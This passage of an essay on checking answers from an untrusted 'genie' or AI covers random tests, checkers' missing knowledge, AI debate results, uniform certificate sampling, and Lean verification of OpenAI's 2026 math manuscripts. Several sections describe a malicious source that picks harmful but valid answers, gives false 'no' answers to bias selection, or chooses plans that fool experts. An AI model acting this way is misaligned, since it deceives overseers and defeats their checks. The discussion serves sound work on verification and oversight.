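|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the random tests meet both targets, but this result depends on how hard the person finds each task, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If the direct multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets too.

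Random checks are much less useful when an error appears in only one place, as can happen in the paper's running example of reviewing a conference schedule. Suppose the schedule has to meet 20 requirements, and an organiser picks requirements at random and checks each with 99% accuracy. By the formula above, a schedule would have to pass 60 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. A good schedule might pass all 60 only 55% of the time. Checking each requirement once would take 20 checks and catch any conflict with probability at least 99%. The random test for matrices works better because even one wrong entry shows up in at least half of the possible tests.

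The theorem doesn't require the person's errors to be independent, but c must hold at every point in the conversation, whatever the language model has said. This is a strong assumption when the model can search for arguments that people misjudge. In the climate example, the experts almost always recognize a bad plan chosen at random, but they are always wrong about one that the genie chose because it fools them.

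### Evidence that comes too early

A competent person can also fail to check a correct answer without making any mistake. In Lou Scheffer's examples, biologists in 1900 lacked the X-ray methods to confirm the structure of DNA, and Archimedes lacked the algebra to follow a proof that no one can square the circle. Scheffer added that a sketch of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would probably have been useless before the mid-20th century, because the proof needs mathematics from that time.

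Scheffer concluded that the genie needs to know the current state of knowledge as well as the question. The verifier V(x, w) then becomes V(x, k, w), where k represents the checker's knowledge and available instruments. He also argued that an NP genie can't settle whether its silence means that there is no evidence or only that this checker wouldn't understand the evidence, because settling that would require a much more powerful kind of genie.

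A longer certificate can sometimes make up for missing knowledge. Archimedes could have learned the algebra from a long enough book and checked each step. No text could have replaced an X-ray image of DNA, but X-ray tubes already existed in 1900. A genie allowed more than 1,000 characters could therefore have explained how to take the image.

A fully formal proof would require even less of Archimedes. Its steps are so small that he could check each one by comparing symbols, without understanding any of them. He would learn that the last line follows from the axioms, but not that it is about circles.

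AI systems that check other AI systems need relevant knowledge too. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Sedoc, Zhang and Foster had one language model defend its answers to multiple-choice questions while another challenged them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and Claude Haiku 4.5 challenging, 77% of the answers to a set of graduate-level science questions passed without revision. About 84% of these were right, a rate roughly 30 percentage points higher than for the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader set of expert questions, the answers that passed with some weaker pairs of models were no more likely to be right than the rest, or were even less likely. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to checkers that lacked the necessary knowledge.

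### Who chooses among the correct answers?

Aegeus, a commenter on Aaronson's post, suggested asking how the pyramids were built. You could check the genie's instructions by following them. If they worked, you would have a way to build a pyramid, but the Egyptians might have used another. Another commenter, jonas, wanted advice that would earn him a certain return on his money. He pointed out that the genie could give him lottery numbers, a stock tip or a discovery to sell to a drug company. Any of these would pass his check, and the genie would choose which one he got.

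That choice can matter a lot. Suppose 1,000 drugs would pass a clinical trial for some disease, but one causes serious harm twenty years later. If you picked a drug at random, you would have a 0.1% chance of getting the harmful one, but a malicious source could give it to you every time.

One way to take the choice away from the source is to add random conditions until only one answer satisfies them all. Valiant and Vazirani's method, which helps a questioner who has to send all their questions at once, can do this too. For example, x₁ ∨ x₂ has three satisfying assignments. Choose a random set of variables, which may be empty, and toss a coin to decide whether the number of 1s among them must be even or odd. Of the eight equally likely conditions, three leave exactly one assignment:

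- x₁ = 0 leaves 0, 1;
- x₂ = 0 leaves 1, 0;
- an even number of 1s in x₁ and x₂ together leaves 1, 1.

If you get one of these conditions, the source can give only one assignment, and each assignment is equally likely to be the one left.

With more assignments, the chances are only roughly equal. If 1,000 assignments satisfy a formula, each meets twelve random conditions with probability 1/4,096. The chance that a particular assignment is the only one left is between about 1/5,400 and 1/4,096.

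In the late 1990s Mihir Bellare, Oded Goldreich and Erez Petrank showed how to make the chances exactly equal with an NP oracle. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Choose random rules that sort all the certificates into imaginary boxes, with enough boxes that each should hold only a few.
2. Ask the oracle whether any box holds more than t certificates, for a suitable limit t. If one does, choose new rules.
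3. Pick a box at random and use the oracle to list its contents.
4. Pick a random number from 1 to t and take the certificate at that place in the list. If the list is too short, go back to step 3.

Suppose four boxes hold 3, 2, 1 and 0 certificates, and t is 3. The boxes have 12 places in total, and the method picks each place with probability 1/12. Each certificate fills one place, so all six are equally likely, and half of the attempts succeed. If you instead picked a random box and then a random certificate from it, the certificate alone in its box would come up three times as often as each one in the fullest box.

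Both methods fail if the source can give a false "no". With twelve random conditions and 1,000 satisfying assignments, usually no assignment meets all the conditions, so a "no" wouldn't surprise you. If one assignment was left, the source could withhold it by claiming that there were none. You would then try new conditions, and the source could keep saying "no" until the assignment left was one it favoured. With the boxes, it could leave certificates out of a list by claiming that there were no more. Every certificate you received would still be valid, so checking them wouldn't reveal the bias.

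A source that can count solutions could prove its "no" answers with the sum-check protocol, but nobody knows how a source that can only answer NP questions could prove them.

A fair choice also doesn't help if most of the answers that pass are bad. In the climate example, 99.9% of the plans that convince the experts wouldn't work, so a plan chosen at random would almost certainly fail.

### 722 manuscripts

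On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, whereas experts often need months or years to review a major proof. These manuscripts therefore often take longer to check than to produce, unlike Cole's factors, which took a long time to find and very little time to check.

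Some of the results have proofs checked in Lean. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that roughly 42% of the main results have versions in Lean. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts 173 manuscripts with Lean projects, about a quarter of the total. The percentages differ because a main result can have several manuscripts.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in the other two, which depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's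 *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, credits outside experts.

A similar case occurred earlier in the year, when OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that one attempt seemed likely to be correct until criticism from experts and others led to a reassessment.

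Few mathematicians have judged the October manuscripts as a whole. Andrew Sutherland of MIT predicts that most of them will prove correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

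Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the texts, he would probably have deleted them. b_jonas expected experts to treat a hint from the genie in much the same way.

Outsiders have even less evidence for judging another of OpenAI's claims. On 26 October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Nobody else can check the proof until the committee releases it.

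### What Lean doesn't check

Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from stated assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalising Goldbach's conjecture wrote "some" instead of "every". The statement would then be that some even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and Lean would accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a proof. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists other ways an automatic translation can go wrong, such as adding a condition, reversing an implication or weakening the conclusion.

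Errors like these also occur in finished projects. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 20 research papers into Lean. Lean accepted the proofs in every project, but when four experts compared 494 of the formal statements with the original papers, they found that 21 didn't match, an average of about one per paper.

One example is a manuscript in OpenAI's October release, which claims that a two-dimensional geometric object with certain properties exists. The Lean theorem doesn't require the object to be two-dimensional, so it proves a weaker claim. OpenAI acknowledges the difference in its notes, but readers can't see it from the theorem itself, which consists of a name that refers to a definition elsewhere. Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI's model Astra wrongly concluded that the theorem matched the claim, even with access to the whole project.

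A correct Lean theorem also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

Astra was asked to write a Lean version of a false proof that factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the left side is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This proof shows that the theorem is true, but the original proof is still wrong.

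They found similar differences in a much more important result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper needs information about four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean project proves a different bound by a different argument.

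Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So readers may have good reason to believe the theorem, but they still have to check the paper's argument separately.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result applies to a method that would work for every text, but people can often settle what a particular theorem means. For example, the formal statement of Kepler's conjecture is a few lines long and uses familiar ideas, so a mathematician can read it directly.

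Even in a large project, people may need to read only a small part. The project about the two-dimensional object contains 4,550 definitions, theorems and other declarations, but only 24 of them determine what the main theorem means. Someone who trusts Lean to check the proof can concentrate on those 24, much as readers of the proof about Pythagorean triples can concentrate on the 19-line program that generated the formula.
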